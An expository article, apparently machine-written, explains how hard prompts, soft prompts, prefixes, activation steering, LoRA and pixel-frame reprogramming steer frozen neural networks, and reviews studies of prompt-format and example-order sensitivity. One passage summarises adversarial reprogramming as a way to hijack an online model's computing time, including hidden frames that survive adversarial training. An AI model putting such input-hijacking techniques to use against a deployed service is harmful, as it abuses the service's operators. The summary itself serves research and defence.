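# How prompts and input embeddings steer what a frozen neural network does

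## How an input reaches a network's behaviour

Prompting changes a trained neural network's behaviour by changing its input, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, billions of them in a large language model) stay the same. A network whose weights no longer change is called frozen. It computes a fixed function, so the same input always gives the same output probabilities. Unless someone alters the calculation while it runs, only a different input can change those probabilities.

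Given the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie" on its own, a language model will continue it, perhaps with "because the ending made no sense". If "Is this review positive or negative?" comes before the sentence, the model will likely answer "negative". If "Translate into German:" comes before it, the likely output is something like "Der Film hat mir nicht gefallen". The weights and the sentence are the same each time, and the text before the sentence determines which task the model carries out.

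### One sentence through a decoder

The models in this example are decoder transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers that share one design but have different weights. A decoder transformer processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The film sentence might become six tokens: "I", "didn", "'t", "enjoy", "the", "movie" (the cuts differ from model to model). Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, used a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens for T5, a family of text models from Google. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, using one column for each token in the vocabulary. The column for "movie" is that token's input embedding, and it stays the same whatever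 the task. Each of these vectors holds 12,288 numbers in GPT-3, the OpenAI model with 175 billion weights that Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Since attention alone ignores word order, the model also needs some signal of each token's position.

Each position in the text now has a vector, which passes through every layer of the network. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from an attention block and once from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and both compute what they add from the vector itself. The vector is therefore a running sum, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) built their analysis of transformers around it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream's value at one position and one layer is called an activation, or hidden state.

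Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. The block multiplies the vector at each position $i$ by three weight matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. To update position $i$, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including $i$, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights:

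$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_{r \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_r/\sqrt{m})}, \qquad t_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $m$ is the length of a key vector and $t_i$ is what the block adds to the stream. The weights are positive and sum to one, so $t_i$ is a weighted average of values. Suppose "movie" could attend to only three tokens, "German", "enjoy" and "the", with scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by $\sqrt{m}$. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the value vector of "German" contributes the most to $t_i$ for "movie". A real block runs several such calculations, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. The restriction to $j \le i$, called the causal mask, prevents information from flowing from a later token to an earlier one.

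The MLP, a small network, then processes each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, either the most likely one or one sampled from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

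An instruction placed before the film sentence doesn't change the sentence's six input embeddings. It adds positions whose keys and values the sentence's tokens can use from the first attention block onwards. If the instruction comes after the sentence, the causal mask prevents it from changing any activation in the sentence, so it can affect the output only through activations at its own and later positions.

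In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) measured how far apart two instructions push the activations for the same content, in three language models and three models that also take images. In one pair, the first instruction was to identify a text's topic and the second was to identify the emotion it expresses. At the last input token, the difference was between 0.0001 and 0.01 on their scale in the early layers, and it grew almost steadily with depth to between 0.1 and 1 near the final layer. This growth does not show that the late layers determine the model's response, since a small difference in the early layers may be enough to determine what the later layers do.

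### Four places to intervene

The simplest way to steer a frozen network is to choose its input tokens. A hard prompt is a sequence of real tokens $S_1,\dots,S_n$ placed before the user's text, written by a person or found by a search program. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) gives the example of putting "Barack" in the context, which makes "Obama" much more likely as the next word. Finding a good hard prompt automatically is difficult because tokens are discrete, so a search program cannot improve a prompt by small steps, such as moving partway from "Translate" to "Classify".

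The input embeddings have no such gaps. A soft prompt is a sequence of learned vectors placed among the input embeddings, and the vectors need not match any token. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts by a method called prompt tuning. They put $p$ vectors in front of the embedded text, ran the frozen model, and measured how much probability it gave to the right answer. Then they traced the error back through all the layers to the prompt and adjusted only those $p$ vectors. For the film sentence, the training data would be labelled reviews, and the result would be a few vectors that serve the same purpose as the question "Is this review positive or negative?". In the largest T5 model, which has 11 billion weights, a soft prompt five positions long has 20,480 numbers to learn. A person cannot read such a prompt,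 because its vectors do not correspond to real words (Hugging Face fine-tuning library documentation, *Soft prompts*).

Like prompt tuning, prefix-tuning reserves some positions before the text. Prompt tuning learns only the input vectors at those positions and lets the network compute the rest, while prefix-tuning learns a separate vector for each position at every layer. In Li and Liang's notation, the activations $h_i$ at a prefix position come directly from a table of free parameters. At every other position, the model computes them as usual from the current token and everything to its left. The prefix activations are therefore the same for every text, and they influence the activations at later positions through attention.

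Activation steering changes activations while the model runs, without adding positions to the input. The simplest way is to add one fixed vector, the steering vector, to the residual stream. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a way to compute this vector without training, by running the model on two contrasting prompts, recording the activations at one layer and subtracting one set from the other. The difference is multiplied by a chosen strength and added to the input of that layer during a new run. For the film sentence, one might contrast a cheerful prompt with a gloomy one to change the mood of the continuation. The vector is added directly to the residual stream at the sentence's own positions, which a prompt can influence only through attention.

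### Why each kind of prompt contains the one before

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) explain in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* why soft prompts are more expressive than hard prompts, and prefixes more expressive than soft prompts. The embeddings of a hard prompt's tokens, used as a soft prompt, give the network exactly the same input, so every hard prompt is also a soft prompt. The reverse is not true, because the embedding matrix has only one column for each token in the vocabulary, and almost every vector a soft prompt could use differs from all of those columns.

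Every soft prompt can also be written as a prefix, made up of the activations that the soft prompt produces at its own positions in every layer. The text positions then attend to the same keys and values as before. But not every prefix can be written as a soft prompt, because a soft prompt's vector at layer 2 is computed from the vectors at layer 1, whereas a prefix can pair any vector at layer 2 with any other at layer 1. For a prompt of one position in a model with $L$ layers and vectors of $d$ numbers, a soft prompt has $d$ numbers to choose and a prefix has $L \times d$. Most prefixes are combinations of vectors that the network would never compute from an input.

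The step from soft prompt to prefix depends on the causal mask, which Petrov and colleagues leave out of their equations on the ground that it does not affect their results. The soft prompt's recorded activations can serve as a prefix for every text only if they are the same for every text, and the mask guarantees this by preventing the prompt positions from attending to the text. In T5's encoder, every position can attend to every other, so the soft prompt's deeper activations change with the sentence that follows, and no single prefix can replace the prompt on all inputs. Lester and colleagues count this variation as an advantage over prefix-tuning, where those activations stay fixed across examples.

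The ladder ranks only what one can put into the network, and two different prefixes may well lead to the same output. A bigger space also does not make the search easier. Li and Liang found that training the prefix directly was unstable, so they generated it from a smaller table through an auxiliary network, which they discarded after training. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, also found prefix-tuning hard to optimise, and its performance did not rise steadily as they added parameters. They suspected a further drawback, since every position a prefix occupies is one fewer for the text itself.

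### Changing the weights instead

The older way to give a network a task is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by continuing training on examples of the task. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, which produces a second model as large as the first. Hu and colleagues put the storage for GPT-3 at 350 gigabytes per task.

Their alternative, LoRA, learns a much smaller change. A weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns becomes

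$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number such as 4. In GPT-3 a query matrix has 12,288 rows and as many columns, about 151 million numbers, and at rank 4 the two thin matrices have 98,304 between them. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. Hu and colleagues describe $W_0$ as frozen, and during training it is, but the network that answers the user multiplies by $W$. In the sense that matters here LoRA changes the weights. It can therefore change the queries and keys themselves, and with them which word in the film sentence attends to which, something a prefix cannot do.

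With GPT-3's 96 layers, simple arithmetic gives the following sizes.

| Method | What one chooses or learns | Amount for GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | five tokens | five choices from the vocabulary |
| Activation steering | one vector at one layer | 12,288 numbers |
| Soft prompt | five vectors at the input | 61,440 numbers |
| Prefix-tuning | five vectors at every layer | about 5.9 million numbers |
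| LoRA | rank 4, query and value matrices | about 18.9 million numbers |
| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 175 billion numbers |

The prefix figure doubles if each position stores a key and a value separately, as in Li and Liang's version for GPT-2. The LoRA row corresponds to a file of about 35 megabytes, one ten-thousandth the size of the full model.

The two approaches also differ in practical ways besides size. Adding a learned LoRA change $BA$ to the weights once avoids extra computation at each run, but everyone who uses that copy of the model then gets the same task. Soft prompts and prefixes are supplied with each input, so a single copy can translate for one user and classify for another in the same batch. Both approaches have lasted. *LoRA* dates from 2021, and *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) reports that a growing number of ready-made LoRA modules are publicly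 available.

### From task labels to instructions

People put the task in front of the text before the idea arose that a model might follow instructions. Raffel and colleagues wanted one format for every language task, so they gave T5 inputs that began with a task label, such as "translate English to German: That is good.", and trained it to produce "Das ist gut." They found that the exact wording of the label had limited impact. Training tied each label to its task, so almost any distinctive string would have worked.

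GPT-3 had no such training on labels. Brown and colleagues left its weights unchanged and gave it a prompt containing an instruction and either no examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) or as many as would fit into a window of 2,048 tokens (few-shot, typically 10 to 100). For the film sentence, a few-shot prompt would list some other reviews, each with its label, and end with "I didn't enjoy the movie" and a blank. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia test, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. But few-shot prompting fell well short of fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where Lester and colleagues cite 71.8 for GPT-3 against 89.3 for a fine-tuned T5 with a sixteenth of the weights. In Li and Liang's preliminary trials, an instruction to summarise a table in one sentence worked with GPT-3 but failed with two smaller models,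 GPT-2 and BART. Learned prompts were an attempt to close the gap with fine-tuning while keeping the model frozen.

These successes and failures raise the questions of how changing a few words, or a few thousand numbers, can select among so many behaviours, and which behaviours no such change can produce. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or recognises one that it met in training. If it only recognises tasks, the prompt can only select among behaviours that the network acquired in training. This is hard to test in language models because their training text contains translations, reviews and instructions of every sort. An image classifier allows a clearer test because its training included no instructions.

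## Image networks given new tasks through their inputs and early layers

An ImageNet classifier sorts photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, made six such classifiers count squares, read handwritten digits and classify tiny pictures without changing the networks' weights. For each network and task, they learned one frame of coloured pixels and put it around every picture.

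### One frame of pixels for each task

In the counting task, each picture was 36 pixels wide and contained between one and ten white squares. Elsayed and colleagues placed it in the middle of an image 299 pixels wide and filled the rest with the frame. The network still produced probabilities for ImageNet categories, so they let the first ten ImageNet labels stand for the numbers one to ten, with "white shark" meaning three and "ostrich" meaning ten. This mapping was arbitrary and stayed fixed during training. The frame alone had to make "white shark" the most likely label for any picture with three squares.

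Training a frame works much like training a soft prompt. Let $\tilde X$ be the small picture on an otherwise empty background, $W$ the table of numbers to learn, and $M$ a mask that is 0 where the picture sits and 1 elsewhere. If $y$ is the right answer and $h(y)$ the ImageNet label that stands for it, the training program looks for

$$\hat W = \arg\min_W \Big[-\log P\big(h(y)\,\big|\,\tilde X + \tanh(W\odot M)\big) + \lambda \lVert W\rVert^2\Big]$$

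over the training pictures. The first term is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The second penalises large numbers in $W$, to reduce overfitting, and the function $\tanh$ keeps every pixel of the frame between −1 and 1, the range of an ordinary image. Around a digit 28 pixels wide, the frame has 265,851 numbers, over four times as many as a five-position soft prompt for GPT-3.

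All six networks counted correctly on 97.6% to almost 100% of 100,000 sampled pictures. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they classified 95.0% to 97.5% of the test digits correctly. Accuracy on the training digits was almost the same, so the frames had not simply memorised examples. CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, was harder, with test accuracies from 58.6% to 69.1%. Elsayed and colleagues compare these accuracies with that of a typical fully connected network on the same pictures. They could not tell whether no better frame existed or training had failed to find one.

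They were concerned about security, since someone could use such a frame to steal computing time from an online service. Smaller and fainter frames still worked, though less well, and so did a version that hid both the frame and the digit inside an ordinary photograph. Adversarial training, a common defence in which a network also learns from manipulated images, made almost no difference. The MNIST score was 97.5% with or without it.

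### How a constant changes the function

Elsayed and colleagues describe the frame as equivalent to a bias in the first layer. A unit in that layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and adds a constant called its bias. If a picture $x$ and a frame $P$ go in together, the weighted sum is $w\cdot(x+P) = w\cdot x + w\cdot P$. The term $w\cdot P$ is the same for every picture, so the frame shifts the sum by a fixed amount, as changing the bias would.

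In a network that only computed such sums, this shift would be nearly useless, because any increase in the score of "ostrich" would be the same for every picture. Reprogramming depends on the nonlinear step that follows the sum. In many networks this step is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A constant can push a unit's sum below zero, so that the unit contributes nothing, or raise it above zero.

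Two units are enough to show the effect. Suppose a picture has two pixels, each black (0) or white (1), and let $s$ be the number of white ones. The frame also has two pixels, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the network computes

$$h_1=\max(0,\;s+p_1),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;s+2p_2),\qquad y=h_1-2h_2.$$

The weights are the same in every row of this table, and only the frame differs.

| Frame $(p_1, p_2)$ | Constants added to the two units | $y$ for $s=0$ | $y$ for $s=1$ | $y$ for $s=2$ | $y$ is above 0.5 when |
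|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | 0 and −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | at least one pixel is white |
| (0, −0.5) | 0 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | exactly one pixel is white |
| (−1, −1) | −1 and −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | both pixels are white |

With the first frame, the second unit receives $s-2$, which is never positive, so it stays off for every picture and the output is $s$. With the second frame, that unit receives $s-1$, so when both pixels are white it has a value of 1, which cancels the first unit's value of 2. The third frame instead raises the first unit's threshold, so one white pixel no longer activates it.

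Without the ReLU step, the output would be $-s+p_1-4p_2$. Each extra white pixel would lower the output by 1 regardless of the frame, and no frame could turn one of these tests into another.

Both units in the example give the two picture pixels equal weight, so no frame can make the output depend on the left pixel alone. Changing the constants only selects among functions that the weights already make possible.

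The frame acts less directly in the ImageNet classifiers because they are convolutional networks. Each first-layer unit covers only a small window of the image, so a unit over the middle of a digit receives no input from the frame. Units in later layers cover wider areas, so the frame's contribution can push a unit that responds to the digit across its threshold.

### Whether the network must have learned anything

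A trained classifier has units that respond to edges, textures and shapes, and a frame of pixels around the input might work by reusing these units. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the MNIST digits, always in the same order, which left no visible shapes. After reprogramming, the trained networks still classified 96.8% to 97.2% of the shuffled digits correctly, so resemblance between digits and photographs cannot explain the result. But when they tried to reprogram networks with random weights, five of the six classified only 10% to 45% of ordinary MNIST digits correctly, where guessing gives about 10%. They concluded that the original training matters, but noted that the random weights might have been badly scaled.

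Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, followed up that suspicion. The networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using a mean and variance recorded during training. An untrained network has only the software's default values of 0 and 1, which leave the activations unscaled. They therefore passed 50 images of random noise through each untrained network so that these layers could record a mean and variance. Then they froze the network and trained only the pixel pattern. They also found it better to stretch the digit to full size and blend it into the pattern, at a weight of about 4.6%, than to use the pattern as a frame around it.

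For the four architectures that both groups tested, the accuracies on MNIST were as follows.

| Network | Trained on ImageNet, 2018 | Random weights, 2018 | Random weights, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 97.5% | 45.4% | 90.2% |
| ResNet V2 50 | 95.0% | 93.3% | 88.8% |
| ResNet V2 101 | 96.6% | 17.6% | 90.9% |
| ResNet V2 152 | 95.3% | 10.3% | 72.0% |

Englert and Lazić changed both the blending and the normalisation, so the last column doesn't isolate the effect of either. It does show that a pixel pattern can make a network classify digits even if the network has learned nothing about images. It's unclear whether that holds for harder tasks. They repeated the test on clothing and cursive Japanese characters, with lower accuracy in several cases, and left more difficult tasks to later work.

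They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights. In their test problem, the two classes are opposite patterns of black and white pixels, with some pixels flipped at random. For a given pair of patterns, some hidden units push the output towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one. The proof constructs an image that leaves the helpful units' weighted sums unchanged and shifts each unhelpful unit's sum by $-\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of pixels and $n$ the number of unhelpful units. With 784 pixels and 50 unhelpful units, the shift is about −4. For inputs of length $\sqrt d$, a unit's sum typically varies by about 1 around zero, so the shift almost always keeps the unhelpful units off. Within certain limits on the size and difficulty of the problem, the accuracy can come arbitrarily close to 100% as the number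 of pixels grows.

The construction needs at least as many pixels as hidden units, because the added image has one free number per pixel and must set one constant per unit independently.

Training can take this flexibility away. Englert and Lazić considered the same kind of network after very long training on two classes that are easy to separate. In the limit, the weights of every active unit point in one of two directions. Moving along the first can then only raise the output, and moving along the second can only lower it, whatever constants one adds. For new tasks that need the opposite response, no added image does better than guessing in the limit, and swapping the two labels beforehand only changes which tasks fail. They proved this for an idealised network and did not test it by experiment, and the ImageNet classifiers clearly kept enough variety among their units to be redirected.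 But the result counts against the idea that more training always makes a network easier to redirect.

### Random weights and learned biases

If constants can switch the unhelpful units off, a large enough random network might contain the right units for any task. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, proved this for networks of the form

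$$y(x) = A\,\phi(Bx + b),$$

where $\phi$ is the ReLU function. They drew the input weights $B$ and the output weights $A$ at random, froze them, and allowed only the biases $b$ to change. Take any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, any tolerance for error, and any probability short of certainty. Their theorem states that there is some width of the hidden layer at which, with that probability, a suitable choice of biases brings the network within the tolerance.

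The proof starts from the classical result that an ordinary network with well-chosen weights can approximate the function. Among enough random units, some will have almost the same weights as the units of that network. The biases then push all the other units below their thresholds, leaving a close copy of the network. In the two-pixel example, no frame could make the output depend on the left pixel alone because neither unit had suitable weights. A wide random layer would very likely include a unit with almost no weight on the right pixel, and switching off the other units would make the output depend almost entirely on the left pixel.

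The proof guarantees only that some width is sufficient. Williams and colleagues judge from their experiments that the widths it uses are orders of magnitude larger than necessary. A network with 32,000 hidden units and a single set of random weights was enough for seven image tasks: handwritten digits, clothing, cursive Japanese characters, and four other sets of written numerals. Each task had its own 32,000 biases. A fully trained network of the same size has about 25 million adjustable numbers, yet it was clearly better only on the Japanese characters.

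Learned biases do more than turn units on or off. Williams and colleagues also trained masks that could only keep or remove each of 10,000 random units. The masks reached 91.9% on MNIST, and the biases reached 93.4%. The masks kept about 4,500 units, while with biases about 6,200 units still varied appreciably from digit to digit. These two sets overlapped more than chance would predict but less than the sets from two separate runs of mask training, so the two methods find related but different solutions.

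The size of the random weights also matters. When Williams and colleagues trained biases in a recurrent network, whose activations feed back into it at the next time step, the network produced a sustained oscillation only if the random weights were large enough. With smaller weights, it produced the first peak and then a flat line. Fully trained networks with the same number of adjustable parameters were not sensitive to their initial weights in this way.

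Williams and colleagues suggest that their findings help explain how prefixes work in language models. The comparison is loose because their method sets the bias of every hidden unit directly, while an added input can shift the hidden units only in combinations that the first-layer weights allow. With a 784-pixel digit image and 32,000 hidden units, those shifts span at most 784 of the 32,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that some input can make a random network do any task.

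### Hundreds of tasks in a network of 32 units

One can also train the weights and the constants together, instead of fixing the weights first and looking for constants afterwards. Thorat, Aldegheri and colleagues (2019) did this in *Modulation of early visual processing alleviates capacity limits in solving multiple tasks*. Attention to a task changes activity even in the earliest visual areas of the brain, and they trained their networks this way to find out when such early changes would be useful.

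They used a network with a single hidden layer of 32, 64 or 128 units. Its tasks were yes-or-no questions about images of digits, such as whether the image shows a 5. To get more tasks, they scrambled the pixels of all the digits in 10, 25 or 50 different orders and treated each digit in each order as a separate object. With 50 orders there were 500 objects and so 500 tasks. A task signal told the network which object to detect by changing two things at each step:

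$$x_n = \max\big(0,\; W_n(g_{n-1}\circ x_{n-1}) + b_n\big).$$

The weights $W_n$ are the same for all tasks, but the biases $b_n$ and the gains $g_{n-1}$ depend on the task signal. Each gain multiplies one incoming activation. Early modulation changes the step from the pixels to the hidden layer, and late modulation changes the step from the hidden layer to the answer.

With late modulation alone, a network with 32 hidden units averaged 87% accuracy across 500 tasks, where guessing gives 50%. Adding early modulation raised this to about 94%. The benefit was larger with fewer hidden units, more tasks or noisier images. Limited capacity could explain these results. If the first step is the same for every task, the 32 units have to carry information about all 500 objects, and late modulation cannot recover anything the hidden layer has lost. Early modulation lets the units carry only what the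 current task needs.

In an appendix, Thorat and colleagues trained the 32-unit network with early modulation alone. At both 250 and 500 tasks, it performed as well as the network with both early and late modulation. Once the hidden layer represents the evidence for the object in question, a fixed last step can turn it into a yes or no. Early modulation also has far more values to adjust, since there are 784 pixels to multiply but only 32 hidden units. But most of the benefit remained when they forced the pixel gains through a narrower pathway with fewer adjustable parameters, so the number of parameters is probably not the main reason for the benefit.

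The images Thorat and colleagues used may have made early modulation look better than it is. The wrong examples were drawn at random from the other 499 objects, only 9 of which share the target's scrambling order, so a network that recognised the order and ignored the digit would score about 99%. When they changed the wrong examples to check for this, accuracy was 94.3% with the same digit in a different order, but only 60.9% with a different digit in the same order. The network had mostly learned to tell the 50 scrambling orders apart. They warn that each order may spread its bright pixels in a characteristic way, which the first step could detect directly, and that this advantage might disappear with natural images.

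Gains mattered more than biases in this network. Switching off the gains after training lowered accuracy by 43 percentage points, while switching off the biases lowered it by only 4. Multiplying a pixel by a task-specific gain amounts to changing the weights attached to it, which adding a bias cannot do. But when Thorat and colleagues trained a network on 250 tasks with biases alone, it reached 90.9%, against 94.7% with both. Biases were therefore enough for most of the task switching when the weights were trained with them. A network trained on 500 tasks reached only 71.1% when its modulations were random and fixed during training.

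### From pixel frames to prompts

Ye, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Reprogrammability*, a survey of ways to redirect frozen networks, treat pixel frames, soft prompts and written prompts as cases of one formula:

$$f'(x) = O\big(f(I(x))\big).$$

Here $f$ is the frozen network, $I$ changes the input, and $O$ turns the network's output into an answer to the new task. For the squares, $I$ adds the frame and $O$ maps "white shark" to three. For the sentence "I didn't enjoy the movie", $I$ adds a question about the review before it, and $O$ may do nothing, because the model's next word is already the answer.

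| Method | What $I$ does | Who or what sets it | What $O$ usually does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel frame | adds pixels to the picture or around it | training | translates old labels into new ones |
| Soft prompt or prefix | adds vectors at the input or in deeper layers | training | nothing, or applies a rule or a small trained classifier |
| Written prompt | adds words or examples | a person | nothing, or extracts the answer by a rule |

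The formula is useful for sorting methods, but it explains very little on its own. Ye and colleagues allow $I$ to be any trained function, and a powerful enough $I$ could solve the task without relying on the frozen network's abilities. The same is true of $O$. The 2018 experiment is informative because it restricted both functions tightly. $I$ put the same frame around every picture, and $O$ used a list of ten labels chosen in advance.

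Separating the two parts does suggest a good experiment, which is to improve $O$ and see how much work is left for $I$. Li, Ansari and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Reprogram Once*, left the input pattern untrained and used all 1,000 outputs of a frozen ImageNet classifier. They ran each training picture through it once and recorded the outputs as a vector $z$. They then gave each new class $c$ the score

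$$g_c(z) = z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \log \pi_c,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average output vector for that class, $\Sigma$ describes how the outputs vary within classes, and $\pi_c$ is the share of training pictures in the class. The highest score wins. This is a standard statistical method called linear discriminant analysis.

Across 12 sets of images, the new readout alone averaged 68.6% with a network called ResNet-18. A method that trained a pixel pattern together with a linear readout for 200 passes over the data averaged 56.3%, although it could in principle have found much the same rule. On most of these tasks, then, the frozen network's outputs already contained the information that separates the new classes. The exception was SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, where the trained pattern and readout reached 82.1% and the new readout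 alone reached 72.3%. With a larger network, the figures were 85.7% and 56.5%. On SVHN, changing the input seems to do something that a better readout cannot replace. These results also make the 2018 accuracies harder to interpret, because each frame may have worked partly by moving information that the network already produced into the ten outputs that counted.

The ReLU explanation of how frames work applies only partly to language models. A question placed before the film sentence acts through attention, and the weight it receives depends on the sentence, so the shift it causes varies from text to text. But the MLP units in each layer have thresholds, or smooth versions of them, and the output of attention can push units across them. Activation steering is the closest parallel to a learned bias, since it adds the same vector whatever the text.

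Ye and colleagues suggest several reasons why all these methods work: networks are very sensitive to their inputs, a changed input may move the new task's data into a region that the network already handles well, and training may have left many separate circuits that a prompt can activate. They also propose that this sensitivity is negligible below some model size and grows with the logarithm of size above it, but they don't say what that size is. They acknowledge that there is no theory of when reprogramming works, and they list as an open question how much it reuses existing features and how much it produces new computations. The results with random networks show that simple tasks don't require features learned from images, but they leave open what happens in a trained network, which has such features.

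A useful theory would predict, before anyone trains a frame or a prompt, whether a given network can do a given task. One earlier proposal was to measure how closely the gradients for different examples align. Englert and Lazić report that this alignment, measured before reprogramming, did not correlate significantly with success. *Model Reprogramming Demystified* (2025) uses a theory that describes very wide networks by a matrix of similarities between examples. It relates a network's performance to the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, and proves that the eigenvalues for the original and reprogrammed networks are proportional. The proof needs additional assumptions, so it is still uncertain how well the theory would predict success for a real classifier, let alone a language model.

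## Small changes of wording and format that change the answers

Even the effect of removing a colon from a written prompt is hard to predict. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured how much accuracy depends on punctuation, spacing and capital letters when a prompt's meaning stays the same. They tested Meta's open LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, two versions of the open model Falcon-7B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These models are now several generations old, and a later dispute about scoring affects how to interpret the results.

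### One task in many formats

Sclar and colleagues generated their prompts with a grammar. A prompt consists of fields, and each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. The grammar can change the separator, the space between fields, the capitalisation of the descriptor, and the way a multiple-choice question numbers its options (A, 1 or I, with or without brackets). It never replaces a descriptor with a synonym, such as "Text" for "Passage". It also excludes unnatural layouts, such as a line break inside a field when only a space separates one field from the next.

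They applied the grammar to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with written instructions. Each prompt contained the instruction, one or five solved examples and the question. The choice and order of the examples stayed fixed, so only the format varied.

In one task, the model reads a short passage and has to decide whether the stereotype in it concerns gender, profession, race or religion. This is one of the most extreme pairs of formats they found:

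| | With colons | Without colons |
|---|---|---|
| First line | `passage:[text]` | `passage [text]` |
| Second line | `answer:[label]` | `answer [label]` |
| Accuracy by probability ranking | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy by prefix matching | 61.2% | 33.2% |

Probability ranking takes the most probable of the valid labels as the model's answer. Prefix matching lets the model write freely and checks whether its text begins with the right label. Removing the colons raises accuracy by 78 points under probability ranking but lowers it by 28 points under prefix matching, so neither figure alone measures how well the model can classify the passages. The 4.3% accuracy with colons under probability ranking is far below the 25% expected from random guessing among four labels, so the ranking must have systematically favoured wrong labels.

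Most format changes matter much less. Changing a single element of a format moved accuracy by at least 5 points in 11% of cases under probability ranking and in 24% under prefix matching. Sclar and colleagues summarise each task by its spread, the accuracy of the best format minus that of the worst. With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 points and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning (extra training on tasks phrased as instructions) did not remove the spread.

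A spread depends only on the best and worst results, so it tends to grow as one tries more formats. The standard deviation gives a better idea of the risk of picking a format at random. For the median task, it was about 4 points across 500 formats.

### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs per task. Sclar and colleagues used 40,000, and chose which formats to test by a method called Thompson sampling. In each round, their program draws a plausible accuracy for every format $i$ from a probability distribution:

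$$\theta_i \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_i + s_i,\;\beta_i + n_i - s_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of questions the program has tried with that format, and $s_i$ is the number the model got right. The constants $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ express a first guess based on the accuracy of the task's original format. The program tests the format with the highest draw on a small batch of new questions and updates its counts. A format with 18 right answers out of 20 usually has a higher draw than one with 4 out of 20, so the program tests it more often. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so its draw can still be the highest. After using half its budget, the program looks for the worst format by picking the lowest draw instead.

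In a trial with 51,200 runs, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the runs equally among the formats gave errors of up to 4 points. With 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, while GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2. The two models' results are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI did not provide the full probabilities, so GPT-3.5 had to be scored by prefix matching.

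A format that worked well for one model often worked poorly for another. When one format beat another on LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so on LLaMA-2-13B only 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format can also change which model scores higher. When either the 13B or the 70B model led by at least 2 points with one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least 2 points with a different format.

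### The order of the examples

Two years earlier, in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had rearranged the solved examples in a prompt without changing their wording. Four labelled film reviews can be arranged in 24 orders. On SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, some orders gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing.

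The largest GPT-3 model was much steadier on this test, averaging 93.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But on Subj, a set of subjective and objective sentences, it averaged 71.2% with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Good orders did not carry over between models. For example, one order gave 88.7% with a GPT-2 model of 1.5 billion weights and 51.6% with one of 0.8 billion.

With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without any labelled test data. They let the model write new reviews, discarded the labels it gave them, and had it classify these reviews again under each order. If $p_v$ is the share of reviews that receive label $v$, the score of an order is

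$$G = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

An order that makes the model label every review "positive" scores 0, and one that produces an even split between two labels scores 0.69, the maximum. Choosing orders with high scores raised the 0.8-billion-weight model's accuracy on SST-2 from 74.5% to 84.8%. The method assumes that the labels should be fairly balanced, so it could pick a poor order for a set of mostly positive reviews.

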